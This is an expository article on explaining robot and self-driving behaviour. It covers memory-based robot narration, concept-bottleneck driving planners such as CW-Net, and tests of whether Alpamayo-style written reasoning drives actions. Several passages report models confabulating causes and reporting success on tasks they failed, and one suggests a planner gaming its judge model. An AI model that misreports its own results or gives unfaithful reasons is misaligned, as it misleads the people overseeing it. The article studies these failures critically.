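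To measure the learning, the researchers asked about an event after its details had expired, told the system to remember such events, and asked again after a similar event. These are the results on recordings from ARMAR-7:

| System | Correct, first round | Correct, second round | At least partly correct, first round | At least partly correct, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets and learns from feedback | 12% | 20% | 24% | 48% |
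| Builds the same kind of tree, forgets nothing | 36% | 22% | 56% | 36% |
| H-EMV from 2024, forgets nothing | 32% | 44% | 54% | 52% |

Feedback helped, since partly correct answers doubled. According to the paper's summary, the new system keeps its accuracy with 45 percent less memory and 35 percent less computing per question. Those reductions match a comparison with the 2024 system on short simulated histories, but there the older system gave more correct answers in the second round, 44 percent against 34. Deciding what to forget also takes many tokens, about 3.4 million on the ARMAR-7 recordings compared with 14,000 to answer a question, although the robot can do this work at night.

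### Fluent statements that no record supports

While the system was running on ARMAR-7, someone asked the robot whether it had reached the fridge, and it said no. When asked why not, it replied that it "did not attempt to reach the fridge", which was a confabulation. The person then asked both questions together, and the robot said that its navigation had been aborted and that its history didn't give the reason. This was the best of the three replies because it said that the cause was missing. The system had searched the tree separately for each question, so its answers could contradict each other.

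Unlike CoBot's templates, a language model can add a claim that has no basis in the data. Programs that translate a language model's activations into text also produce such claims. With robot recordings, these errors can arise at several stages, and later stages usually cannot detect them.

Many errors begin when a model describes an image. *Guardian* (2025) presents a vision-language model that writes out its reasoning before judging whether a robot succeeded. People examined 100 of its judgments about a real robot arm. Three quarters of the incorrect judgments began with a mistake in describing the scene, and the rest with bad reasoning from the description. The final judgment always matched the written reasoning, so the text looked coherent even when it described something that hadn't happened. In a memory tree, such a mistake can spread to every summary built on it.

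Images of a failure sometimes don't show its cause. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, simulated grasps that failed because the grip was weak, the object was heavy or its surface was slippery. A small program trained on force readings identified the cause 99 percent of the time, but no program trained on images exceeded 55 percent. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of causes made this likely, since a camera can't see weight or friction. Given images, six vision-language models did no better than always guessing the most common cause, and their stated confidence didn't indicate when they were right. Some often chose "cannot be determined", but this wasn't reliable evidence of caution. When the researchers moved that option from the end of the list to the beginning, refusals fell from 78–100 percent to 0–6 percent in three of the six cases tested.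 When the models received the force data as ten lines of text, four of the six did better than always guessing the most common cause.

A robot that lacks the evidence for a diagnosis can ask a person, and Pathak and Krishna calculate when it should. Every repair carries a penalty of 1 unit, a wrong one adds 10, and asking a question adds 3. The person's answer is right 80 percent of the time. If *p* is the chance that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected penalty is 11 − 10*p* for acting and 6 − 1.5*p* for asking, so the robot should ask whenever *p* is below about 0.59. The models asked about equally often regardless of the penalty for a question. Pathak and Krishna therefore recommend that engineers base the decision on measured accuracy rather than the model's confidence.

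Summarising introduces other errors, including one in RONAR's published example. Its internal summary puts the camera at 76.49 percent of its maximum turn to the left, but also describes it as "facing mostly straight ahead". At least one of these descriptions must be wrong, and a narration without numbers would include only the second. Vague summaries can also make a search fail. Bärmann and colleagues examined 20 wrong or partly wrong H-EMV answers about ARMAR-7 and found that 19 involved a failed search and seven involved a badly built tree. One summary stated only that the robot had "performed various actions", which gives a model searching for the milk no reason to open that branch.

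In the final step, the model can draw a conclusion that the record doesn't support. *Skeptic* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that tried to open a drawer but closed its gripper on air. The software correctly reported that the gripper had closed. The language model writing the robot's programs concluded that the drawer was mechanically blocked, and the system reused this conclusion to give up on another task with the same drawer. Zhu and colleagues' "grasp" test would make a similar mistake, but here the model also invented a physical reason for the failure.

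Sun and colleagues' remedy is a log that labels the origin of each entry. For a failed attempt to pick up a bowl, it contains the following:

| Entry | Origin |
|---|---|
| The jaws closed to 4.0 millimetres | Robot reading |
| Nothing was between the finger pads; the nearest surface was 2.6 centimetres further on | Depth image |
| The gripper closed on nothing | Inference |

The labels let the model check an inference against the measurements behind it. The number of tasks it wrongly declared impossible fell from an average of 19.5 to 8.5 out of 60. The method also imposes stricter rules on which lessons the robot may reuse, so the log may not be the only cause of the drop.

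More capable models still make this kind of error. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF*, gave language models control of a simulated arm in 40 tasks with hidden traps, such as a lock that opens only anticlockwise. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the first attempt in 50 percent of trials and Claude Opus 5.5 in 47.5 percent. Revealing the hidden cause removed most of their errors, so their main weakness was working out what had gone wrong. When a failure was hard to see, the models often noticed something odd, explained it away and reported success. *From Language to Action* (2026) also found language models reporting success on robot tasks that they had failed. A narration based on such a report would describe a failed task as a success.

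### Letting an ontology supply the facts

Taking the facts from the robot's own software reduces these errors. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) describes a system that gives a language model information from the robot's modules. The system correctly explained every failure to locate an object and 79 percent of errors in the robot's record of its surroundings, while a vision-language model without that information did considerably worse. But the system still relies on the language model to draw conclusions from the information.

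In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) use a language model only to word the explanations. The facts come from an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. Each fact is a triple, such as (plan Y, is more expensive than, plan X), and logical rules derive new triples from old ones.

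In the experiment, a robot arm helped a person inspect the metal cases of 12 computer drives. The researchers recorded 18 runs and measured each run's duration, number of tasks and "cost", meaning the number of times the robot was unsure and left a case for the person. To decide which values were typical, a program sorted the 18 values of each measure and found the narrowest range that contained at least 68 percent of them, or 13 runs. A run counted as typical if all three of its values fell within these ranges.

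An existing algorithm then retrieved the facts that distinguish two runs and joined them into text. The text was accurate but hard to read, with phrases such as "is cheaper plan than and is shorter plan than". A language model, instructed to make it shorter and easier to read while keeping its meaning, wrote "Plan X is cheaper, faster, shorter, and better than Plan Y". It then gave the figures, all of which match the original: 28.20 time units, 12 tasks and a cost of 0 for X, against 40.35, 18 and 3 for Y.

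The researchers compared all 153 pairs of runs at three levels of detail:

| Level of detail | Words before | Words after | Reading ease before | Reading ease after | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28 | 19 | 87 | 86 | 0.71 |
| Medium | 742 | 105 | 68 | 81 | 0.87 |
| High | 1,789 | 132 | 48 | 85 | 0.79 |

The texts became much shorter and, at the two higher levels, easier to read. In one clear exception, the model cut a text from 4,876 words to 941 but made it even harder to read.

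The evidence that the rewriting preserved the meaning is weaker. The similarity score compares how often each word occurs in the two texts and ignores word order, so "plan X is cheaper than plan Y" and "plan Y is cheaper than plan X" would score a perfect 1 although they contradict each other. Because the facts are triples, a program could check the meaning better by converting the rewritten text back into triples and rejecting any that the ontology doesn't contain. The researchers also did not test the explanations on listeners, who might think "cheaper" refers to money or electricity when it means that the robot was unsure less often.

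An ontology also can't supply a fact that nobody has put into it. This one records how many times the robot was unsure about a drive case, but not why. A neural network inspected the photographs, and the robot left a case for the person whenever the network's confidence fell below a threshold. To explain why the robot left a particular case, the system would need information from inside the network.

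## CW-Net: a self-driving car that shows the concepts it decides by

The network that inspected the drive cases could output a confidence score but no reason, because its internal numbers had no names. CW-Net, short for concept-wrapper network, is a network for a self-driving car in which some of the internal numbers do have names. Eoin Kenny, Momchil Tomov, Julie Shah and colleagues at MIT and Motional, a robotaxi company, published it in *Nature* on 2 September 2026. Shah had earlier worked with Hayes on describing controllers by watching them run.

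While the car drives, a dashboard shows values for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, calls these explanations causally faithful, because the last stage of the car's planner acts only on the concepts. The hallway robot's captions of its camera images were not faithful in this sense, because they had no effect on where it drove.

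### Putting named concepts inside the planner

The planner is the program that decides where the car goes next. Motional's planner does this by comparing candidate paths. A path includes speeds, so braking to a halt and driving on in the same lane count as two candidates. In outline, a neural network *g* processes the scene *s* together with each candidate *p*ᵢ and produces a list of internal numbers *h*ᵢ. A final stage *f* then turns those numbers into a score *r*ᵢ:

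*h*ᵢ = *g*(*s*, *p*ᵢ)

*r*ᵢ = *f*(*h*ᵢ)

The car follows the path with the highest score.

CW-Net inserts a layer *k* that converts *h*ᵢ into one value for each named concept. A new final stage *f*′ computes the score from these values alone:

*c*ᵢ = *k*(*h*ᵢ)

*r*ᵢ = *f*′(*c*ᵢ)

Researchers call a network with such a layer a concept bottleneck model, because all the information that reaches the decision must pass through the concepts. A person who sees that a concept has the wrong value can overwrite it and let the model decide again (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025, *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*).

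In a made-up example with three concepts, the final stage adds 5 times the value for "keeping up with traffic" and subtracts 10 times each of the other two values. CW-Net's real final stage is more complicated.

| Candidate path | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to cyclist | Keeping up with traffic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −5.5 |
| Slow down | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −4.5 |
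| Stop | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −3.0 |

The car stops. If an engineer sets "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero in all three rows, the scores become 3.5, 1.5 and −1.0, and the car keeps its speed. Setting "close to cyclist" to zero raises every score by 1, so the car still stops. By this counterfactual test, the stopped-vehicle concept caused the stop, not the cyclist concept. The test depends on how the values differ between paths, which a dashboard with a single value per concept would not show.

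Training had two aims. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained CW-Net to recognise concepts on 130 million examples of driving scenes, each with several labelled concepts. They also designed it to imitate the driving decisions of existing planners, so that adding the layer wouldn't make the car drive worse. Parisini and colleagues give the general formula for training a concept model on two such aims at once:

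total error = λ × (error in the concepts) + (error in the decision)

Training adjusts the network to minimize this total. The number λ sets how much the concepts count toward it. If λ were zero, the units in the concept layer could stand for anything that helps the car drive, regardless of the names the engineers had given them.

Concept layers often make a model less accurate because they restrict the information that reaches the decision. Tomov reports that CW-Net's driving capability differed by less than 1 percent from that of top driving algorithms. Average performance can be similar even when decisions differ in rare situations, which are the ones a safety driver most needs to predict. MIT News adds that the method leaves the original deep learning model unaltered. But the scores come from a final stage that uses concepts as input, so the dashboard explains the planner with CW-Net inside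 it. If a company drove with the original planner and ran CW-Net only to produce explanations, the claim that the displayed concepts cause the car's decisions would no longer hold.

### Two stops and what caused them

The team put CW-Net into a Motional robotaxi and drove it on a private track with a safety driver at the wheel. Tomov says they used an earlier, experimental planner with "notable gaps", which made the car more likely to behave in unexpected ways that they could use CW-Net to explain.

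In one case the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. The dashboard instead showed a stopped vehicle as the cause, although there was none on the track ahead. The car still stopped after the researchers took the cone away.

Removing the cone was a counterfactual test of the driver's explanation, and the explanation failed. It tested the dashboard's explanation less well, because the researchers had changed nothing about the imaginary vehicle. The cone and the vehicle might each have been enough to stop the car, like the trolley and the shoe in the corridor. A direct test, which CW-Net's design makes fairly easy, would be to set the stopped-vehicle concept to zero on the recorded scene and check whether the planner then chose to drive on.

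Tomov describes the planner as "hallucinating" a vehicle on the basis of its training data. The dashboard can support the claim that the planner hallucinated, because it shows that the concept was active, but it can't show that the training data was the cause. To find out what activated the concept, an engineer has to investigate the layers underneath, where the numbers are unlabelled. Knowing about the imaginary vehicle was still useful, because a driver who blames the cone will expect a normal drive once the cone is gone, and will be surprised when the car brakes on an empty track.

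In the more serious case, the car stopped each time it approached a cyclist, so the driver believed that it had taken the cyclist into account. But the "close to cyclist" value was low, and the driver began to take more care. Later analysis showed that the planner had been choosing paths that would have led to a collision, and that a backup braking system had overridden them.

Accounts of this case differ on what went wrong. MIT News says the model "wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist". The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* says more precisely that the car's perception software had detected the cyclist but the experimental planner was not set up to use data about cyclists. Tomov also says the car as a whole detected the cyclist properly. The difference matters for the repair, because better cameras wouldn't help a planner that never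 receives the detection result.

If the planner received no data about cyclists, its cyclist concept could respond only to things that tend to accompany them, such as a certain kind of street. The value might then have been just as low with five cyclists in front of the car. A driver could easily take the low value to mean that the planner failed to detect this cyclist, and expect it to detect the next one. An engineer could test whether the concept responds to cyclists by replaying the scene with the cyclist deleted and checking whether the value changed.

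The car's backup system caused the cyclist stop, and CW-Net displays only concepts from the planner. The stop is therefore a counterexample to Tomov's claim that if the car brakes, "it's because a given concept triggered it". The corridor robot's stop also came from a separate program, which an explanation of its controller would not have covered. In the cyclist case, CW-Net still helped because the driver could see that its display didn't match the stop, which justified caution, but the team had to analyse the rest of the car to find the cause. A dashboard that also showed when the backup system was braking would have shown the driver the cause immediately.

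### Predicting the car

A few drives with a specialist safety driver on a private track can show that the display is useful, but they provide little evidence about other people. The researchers therefore also ran studies online.

The Rundown describes one online study with nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another that analysed answers from 99 people who passed attention checks. The larger study compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. This is a demanding comparison because people can already infer a good deal about what a car will do next from a drop in its speed. The researchers reported that explanations improved people's predictions, including during surprising events.

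A person was driving the car in Las Vegas when the team made the public-road recordings for the 99-person study, so the planner did not cause the car's movements. The study can show that concepts help people predict what will happen in traffic, but not that a displayed concept made the car do anything. Evidence of that has to come from the network's design and the track tests. None of the studies shows that CW-Net prevents crashes.

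Drivers also needed time to interpret the displayed probabilities, according to The Rundown's summary of the CW-Net project page. The page calls CW-Net a proof of concept, tested in a limited number of scenarios and with one type of planner, and says that a display in a production car must not distract drivers. At 50 kilometres an hour a car covers about 14 metres a second, so a driver who studies the dashboard for two seconds travels about 28 metres without watching the road properly. In the cone and cyclist cases the car stopped repeatedly, which gave the driver several chances to notice a pattern, but a driver who meets a fault for the first time in traffic has only one.

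For this reason, the display seems better suited to testing than to everyday driving. Kenny told MIT News that the data could also go to an engineer, who can replay a recording repeatedly. They can also treat a concept value as a suggestion for the next experiment, as the team did with the cone, while a driver has to act on it immediately.

### Wrong about the road, right about the planner

The Rundown notes that CW-Net misclassifies some concepts in the paper's supplementary results. Precision and recall measure such errors. Precision is how often a concept is present when the program reports it, and recall is how often the program reports a concept when it is present.

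In a made-up recording of 10,000 moments, the car is approaching a stopped vehicle in 300 of them. A program with a recall of 80 percent correctly reports 240 of the 300. If its precision is 25 percent, it makes 960 reports in total, so 720 are false alarms. The program is wrong in only about 7 percent of the moments without a stopped vehicle, but there are so many of those moments that false alarms outnumber correct reports by three to one. For this reason, concepts that are rare on the road tend to have low precision, even if the program recognises them fairly well.

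Figures like these would be unacceptable for a dashboard meant to tell the driver what is on the road, but CW-Net is meant to show what the planner is using, which can differ from what is there. On the track with the cone, it reported "approaching stopped vehicle" when there was no stopped vehicle. If the planner braked because of that concept, the report still correctly explained the braking. A more accurate concept layer that reported an empty road would have hidden the planner's mistake, unless the planner also stopped making it.

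Errors of this kind would still weaken the explanation, because a false alarm can have two causes. The planner may represent a vehicle that isn't there, as Tomov believes it did on the track. The unit labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" may also respond to something else that is a good reason to slow down, such as a narrowing road. In both cases the unit makes the car brake and the dashboard shows the same words, but in the second case the words are wrong about the planner as well as the road. An engineer who trusted them would add more stopped vehicles to the training data without fixing the fault.

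### Concept leakage

A concept's value can also carry information about something other than the concept, because a number such as 0.74 can hold more information than a yes or no. Researchers call this concept leakage. Suppose the stopped-vehicle unit gives 0.71 on a dry road and 0.74 on a wet one. The final stage could learn to brake earlier at 0.74, but a driver would draw the same conclusion from either number, and the dashboard wouldn't show that the road was wet.

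Parisini and colleagues demonstrated leakage with a small artificial task. A model had to learn two yes-or-no concepts and answer yes if at least one was present. When they trained the concepts separately and rounded them to 0 or 1, the values stayed close to the true ones. When they trained everything together with λ at 0.01, the training on the concepts was weak, which let the model store its answer in the value meant for a concept. The value for the first concept looked more like the final answer than like the concept, and it could also be used to tell whether the second concept was present.

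They express this kind of leakage in terms of mutual information *I*, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. If *c* is the true concept, *ĉ* the model's value for it and *y* the correct decision, information about the decision has leaked into the concept when

*I*(*ĉ*; *y*) > *I*(*c*; *y*).

In a driving model, this would mean that you could predict whether the car should brake better from the number on the dashboard than from whether a stopped vehicle is actually there.

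Training for the two aims separately reduces the pressure to store extra information, but doesn't remove it. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found leakage even when the concept layer had learned nothing about the final task. In experiments with handwritten digits, a unit trained to recognise the digit 4 also preserved much of the variation among the other digits. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it tends to get a higher value, and a later stage can use such differences to tell the other digits apart. Leakage also grew as the researchers added more random concepts unrelated to the task.

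None of these studies tested CW-Net, but its task has features that could cause leakage. Parisini and colleagues list an incomplete set of concepts among the main causes. They give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to grade. Good driving also depends on many factors, and MIT News mentions covering more concepts as future work. A planner also has to rank paths that differ only slightly. Paths with identical concept values must get identical scores, so small differences in those values have to encode whatever makes one path slightly better than another.

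The difference of less than 1 percent therefore has two possible explanations. The researchers may have chosen concepts that capture nearly everything the planner needs, or the concept values may carry the missing information in hidden form, because leakage lets a model perform better than its named concepts alone would allow. Driving scores can't distinguish the two. They also don't show how a driver should read the dashboard. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) explains that, with leakage, a value no longer stands for the probability that the concept is present.

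### Causal numbers, uncertain names

The claim of causal faithfulness is sound for the numbers in the concept layer, because the network is built so that the score depends on them, and changing them can change the path. But the design doesn't establish whether the concept names are right.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, show how far names and numbers can separate. Many recent concept models compute the concepts by multiplying the internal numbers *h* by a table of weights *W*₁, and the answer by multiplying the concepts by a second table *W*₂. Two multiplications of this kind are equivalent to one:

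*W*₂(*W*₁*h*) = (*W*₂*W*₁)*h* = *Wh*

The model can therefore give the same answers as a model with no concept layer, whatever the concepts are. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts in an image classifier with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law. The classifier still got more than 85 percent of images right. Overwriting the value of a random string could change the classifier's answer, so the string would count as a cause of that answer, but nobody would learn anything from its name.

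CW-Net's concept layers are non-linear (they do more than multiply and add), so they do not necessarily collapse in this way. Tapli and colleagues recommend the same kind of non-linear step to stop the model from cancelling out the concept layer, although values between 0 and 1 can still leak information. Their experiment suggests a test for CW-Net. Engineers could train a second version on shuffled labels, so that "close to cyclist" marks an arbitrary set of scenes. If that version drove as well as the original, good driving would not be evidence that the concept names mean anything.

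Overwriting concepts gives more direct evidence. Parisini and colleagues regard a model's performance after people correct its concepts as the only robust indicator that people can interpret it. For a car, engineers could collect recordings in which a concept was wrong, set it to the correct value and check whether the planner then chose a better path. If correcting "approaching stopped vehicle" made the car drive past the cone but also ignore a red light, the unit would contain information about more than stopped vehicles.

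The simplest protection is to round every value to 0 or 1 before it reaches the final stage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) calls these hard labels, as opposed to soft labels, which keep the full value. Drivers could read hard labels faster than probabilities, but the car would probably drive worse. Ten hard concepts allow only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and most candidate paths in a scene would share the same few. A gentle stop and an abrupt one might both produce "approaching stopped vehicle: yes, close to cyclist: no", and the planner would have no basis for choosing the gentle one. Engineers could add concepts for harsh braking and every other distinction a good driver makes, but the list would become too long to read while driving. Driving models that write sentences avoid a fixed list of concepts, but they lack a layer that forces every decision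 through the displayed words.

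## Alpamayo: driving and robot models that write their reasoning before acting

Alpamayo, a family of driving models from the chipmaker NVIDIA, writes a sentence such as "Slow down for the cyclist ahead" and then produces a path for the car to follow. It is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns images and instructions into movements. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, the sentence could be one of the movement's causes. In 2026 several research groups tested whether it is.

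### From commentary to control

For BDD-X, an early collection of driving explanations from 2018, Jinkyu Kim and colleagues asked people to watch videos of human driving and write what each driver was doing and why. The annotators could only infer the drivers' reasons from the video. The researchers then trained a network to write similar sentences about a driving network's actions. In 2023 the British company Wayve presented LINGO-1, which learned from drivers who explained their decisions aloud as they drove, much as the Frogger players had. LINGO-1 only commented on driving, while LINGO-2, from 2024, also drove the car.

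In 2024 Michał Zawalski and colleagues introduced a similar method for robot arms, called embodied chain of thought, in which the model writes a plan, the current step and the positions of objects before the robot moves. A person can then correct the robot by editing the text. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in September 2025, also alternates between writing and moving. When asked to sort laundry by colour, it first writes which clothes belong in which bin and then which item to pick up next.

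### What a driving model writes

Alpamayo takes images from several cameras, the car's recent movement and a text prompt as input. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), a vision-language model processes this input and writes its reasoning, and each of the model's layers stores numbers for every piece of image and text. A second network, the action expert, refines random noise into a path. Each of its layers can look up everything that the matching layer of the vision-language model has stored.

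NVIDIA calls the written reasoning a "chain of causation" because it is meant to link a driving decision to its causes. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the company built the training sentences with automatic labelling and human help, then used reinforcement learning to make the text and the path agree.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, a study led from Stanford University, trained a planner that writes more than Alpamayo's single sentence. For a fallen tree, one of the paper's examples, a shortened output might look like this:

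```
scene          two-lane road with a dashed centre line;
               a fallen tree blocks this lane, the other is clear
justification  the tree leaves no room in this lane, and the
               dashed line allows the car to change lanes
manoeuvre      speed: adapt to the road; direction: change lane left
path           24 points, a quarter of a second apart
```

The planner learned this format from texts that Google's Gemini model wrote about recorded drives. Gemini received a camera image with the car's later path drawn on it in red, and a chart of the car's speed. It had to justify the manoeuvre from the scene alone, without mentioning the red line or the chart. Gemini did not have the driver's reason, so its justifications are rationales written after the fact. A planner that imitates them may not be giving the reasons for its own path.

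### How a path can bypass the words

Foutter and colleagues describe a model of this kind with a formula. If *o* is what the car observes, *z* the text and *a* the path, the model's policy is

π(*a*, *z* | *o*) = π(*z* | *o*) × π(*a* | *z*, *o*)

The first factor is the probability of the text given the observation, and the second is the probability of the path given both. Because *o* appears in the second factor, the path can depend directly on the images and might not depend on the text at all. In Alpamayo, the stored numbers for the images make this direct dependence possible.

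In a faithful model, as Foutter and colleagues define it, each step would depend only on the step before:

π(*a*, *z* | *o*) = *p*(*z*₁ | *o*) × *p*(*z*₂ | *z*₁) × *p*(*z*₃ | *z*₂) × *p*(*a* | *z*₃)

Here *z*₁ is the scene description, *z*₂ the justification and *z*₃ the manoeuvre. The images affect the path only through the words, which a counterfactual can test. Suppose the planner has written "keep lane" on a straight road, and an engineer replaces this with "turn right" and lets the planner continue. If the text determines the path, the car will turn right, although the images still suggest going straight. If the car stays in its lane, the decision came from the images. Foutter and colleagues use this example to define faithfulness, but they consider it generally impractical to train directly on such interventions.

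A car that followed the definition literally would also drive poorly. The planner has eight labels for speed and twelve for direction, so it can name at most 96 manoeuvres and must use the same "turn right" for every corner in a city. The car's path has to fit the kerb, which the label doesn't describe. It is more reasonable to require that the words determine which manoeuvre the car makes and the images determine its exact shape. The test still works, since after "turn right" a right turn that follows the kerb would pass and a path straight ahead would fail.

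### Editing the reasoning

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this type on four driving models, including Alpamayo-R1 and the later Alpamayo-1.5. They let each model write its reasoning, edited the text, and had the model produce a path from the edited text and the original images. Some edits reversed the decision, for example by changing a stop for a pedestrian to a statement that the road was clear. Others inserted a decision from another scene, replaced the text with dots or deleted it.

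Because a network may react to a mere change of wording, the researchers also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

effect of meaning = (path change after the edit) − (path change after the paraphrase)

In a hypothetical example, if reversing the decision moved the path by 0.5 metres on average and a paraphrase moved it by 0.3, only the 0.2-metre difference would count as an effect of the meaning.

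The edits changed the paths much less than blanking the camera images did, across different model designs and test collections. Blanking the cameras is a severe standard, because it removes the road as well as the reason to stop. A better standard would be the distance between the path of a car that stops and the path of one that keeps going. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car that keeps its speed travels about 50 metres further in six seconds than one that brakes firmly to a halt. If replacing "stop" with "keep going" moves the end of the path by only a metre or two, the word did not determine whether the car stopped.

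Manalu and colleagues also edited the images. They erased the object that a model had named in its reasoning, such as a pedestrian, along with its shadow and reflections, then ran the model again to test whether the text and the path respond to the object. Even if both do, the text may not have caused the path, since each could respond to the images separately. Overall, the researchers conclude that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving. They also describe an earlier study by Song and colleagues, who found that driving models could still plan well without written reasoning and suggested that the text might be a by-product.

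A model that is good at talking about causes won't necessarily take them into account when driving, either. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with questions about road scenes. For instance, a car at a junction can proceed because the light is green, a pedestrian beside the crosswalk would matter only after stepping out, and a parked car is irrelevant. The best model answered 70.6 percent of the questions correctly, and four models did worse than random guessing. The models also had to plan paths under changed conditions, such as a red light. Across the models, accuracy on the questions did not correlate statistically with accuracy on the paths. Some paths changed too much, and others stayed close to the path for the original scene.

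Written reasoning can have a large effect in other models. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tested a robot model that writes its reasoning before acting. When the researchers swapped an item in its instruction and the model reasoned from the altered version, its success rate fell by 85.8 percentage points, to 11.5 percent. When they kept the wrong instruction but inserted the reasoning for the correct one, success rose to 59.3 percent, with an improvement on every task. According to the paper, text that only restated what the camera image already determined could not have had this effect. Success was still 38 points below normal, while the researchers had predicted a shortfall of 5 to 15, so the wrong instruction evidently also affected the movements without passing through the text.

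The difference between this robot and the driving models may come from their tasks. When several objects are within reach, a robot needs words to determine which one to pick up. On a road, the images and the car's speed often leave only one sensible action, so a network can learn to drive while relying little on its own text.

### Better paths without better reasons

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's driving without changing its reasoning. Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of Alpamayo, saved before and after this training. For 200 samples, an annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning differed and whether each text fitted the scene. The researchers separately measured which version's path was closer to the recorded drive.

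The later version's steering improved most reliably when its text was also better. But it often improved when neither text fitted the scene, and even when the earlier version's text was better. When the two versions' texts were of similar quality, speed accuracy improved about as much with ungrounded texts as with grounded ones. Foutter and colleagues call the connection inconclusive, which seems right for 200 samples divided into six categories. The comparison can't show that the text had no effect on the path, because nobody changed the text.

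Pinocchio, a small vision-language model, was built as a critic to train for better reasoning. It checks five links between the image, the text and the path. Its training data came from 40,000 records, some with deliberately added contradictions. Gemini labelled the records as consistent or inconsistent. As a check, four people labelled 100 of the texts, and Gemini agreed with their majority in 87 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the link. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy, which gives consistent and inconsistent cases equal weight, was 87 percent.

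The researchers then trained the planner by reinforcement learning, with a reward for paths close to the recorded drive and for texts that Pinocchio accepted. They compared it with a planner rewarded only for its path, and with one whose reward also compared its text with the reference reasoning, similar to NVIDIA's method for Alpamayo. These are the results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States:

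| | Path reward only | Alpamayo-style reward | Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene description fits the image | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Justification follows from the scene | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Manoeuvre follows from the justification | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Path carries out the manoeuvre | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Path matches the justification | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| Consistent overall | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |
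| Average path error (lower is better) | 4.17 | 4.28 | 4.32 |

The 4 and 18 percent gains in faithfulness that the paper reports are percentage-point differences in overall consistency. Pinocchio mainly improved how well the words matched the path, while the Alpamayo-style reward did better at matching the words to the scene. Gemini produced both these scores and the labels that Pinocchio learned from, so the planner may partly have learned to write texts that Gemini wrongly rates as consistent. Its path error was also about 4 percent higher than that of the planner trained on paths alone.

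For a harder test, the researchers had Gemini add hazards to 66 of the German scenes, including fires, oncoming vehicles in the car's lane and falling cyclists. In one scene with a cyclist, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield but steered without slowing down. The planner trained only on paths wrote that it should slow down but sped up, while the planner trained with Pinocchio wrote about the cyclist and braked.

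That planner named the hazard as its reason and responded correctly in both its text and its path in 7.6 percent of scenes, compared with 4.6 percent for Alpamayo-1.5. The paper reports this as a 1.6-fold gain, but it amounts to five scenes against three, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither model would be safe to rely on in such situations.

When text and path were scored separately, the Pinocchio planner's path responded to the hazard in 21 scenes (31.8 percent), but its text did so in only 12 (18.2 percent). The path therefore responded properly in at least nine scenes where the text did not. Even though the planner was trained for consistent reasoning, the images seem to have influenced its path without going through the text.

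### Why consistent text can still be unfaithful

Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful planner, by their definition, would pass all five consistency checks, so an inconsistent text can't be faithful. In a faithful planner, each step comes only from the one before, so the path has no other source that could contradict the text. The proof assumes a perfect judge and that the words have their ordinary meaning inside the network. Without the second assumption, a planner in which "turn right" reliably caused a left turn would depend on its text and still fail the checks.

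Text that matches the car's path doesn't necessarily give the real reason for it. Suppose a car approaches a red light behind another car. The planner describes the junction, writes that the light requires a stop, chooses "stop" and produces a path that ends at the line. This passes every check, but the network may have computed the path from the brake lights of the car in front, which are not in the text. The text and path could match at a thousand such junctions, and the car could still drive through the first red light it meets with no car ahead. Covering the traffic light in the recorded images, or overwriting "stop", and checking whether the path changes would expose the problem before that happens.

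Training for consistency has the same weakness. It can raise the reward by making the path depend on the text, or by making the text a better forecast of a path that the images determine anyway. A good forecast is useful to a passenger, who reads "change lane left" and is ready when the car moves over, but an engineer who wants to know why the car changed lanes needs the text to be a cause of the path.

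### Matching movements to the plan while the robot works

A robot can also write a correct plan and then fail to follow it. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that wrote that it needed to pick up the soup and then grasped the cream cheese. On the familiar tasks in the paper's smallest data set, the written plans were always correct, and most failures came from the movements.

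SEAL checks movements before the robot makes them. The model writes the next step of its plan and generates ten candidate sequences of movements. A simulator predicts how each sequence would end. GPT-4o receives the starting image, the predicted final image and the written step, and judges whether the step would succeed. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes. SEAL requires no further training.

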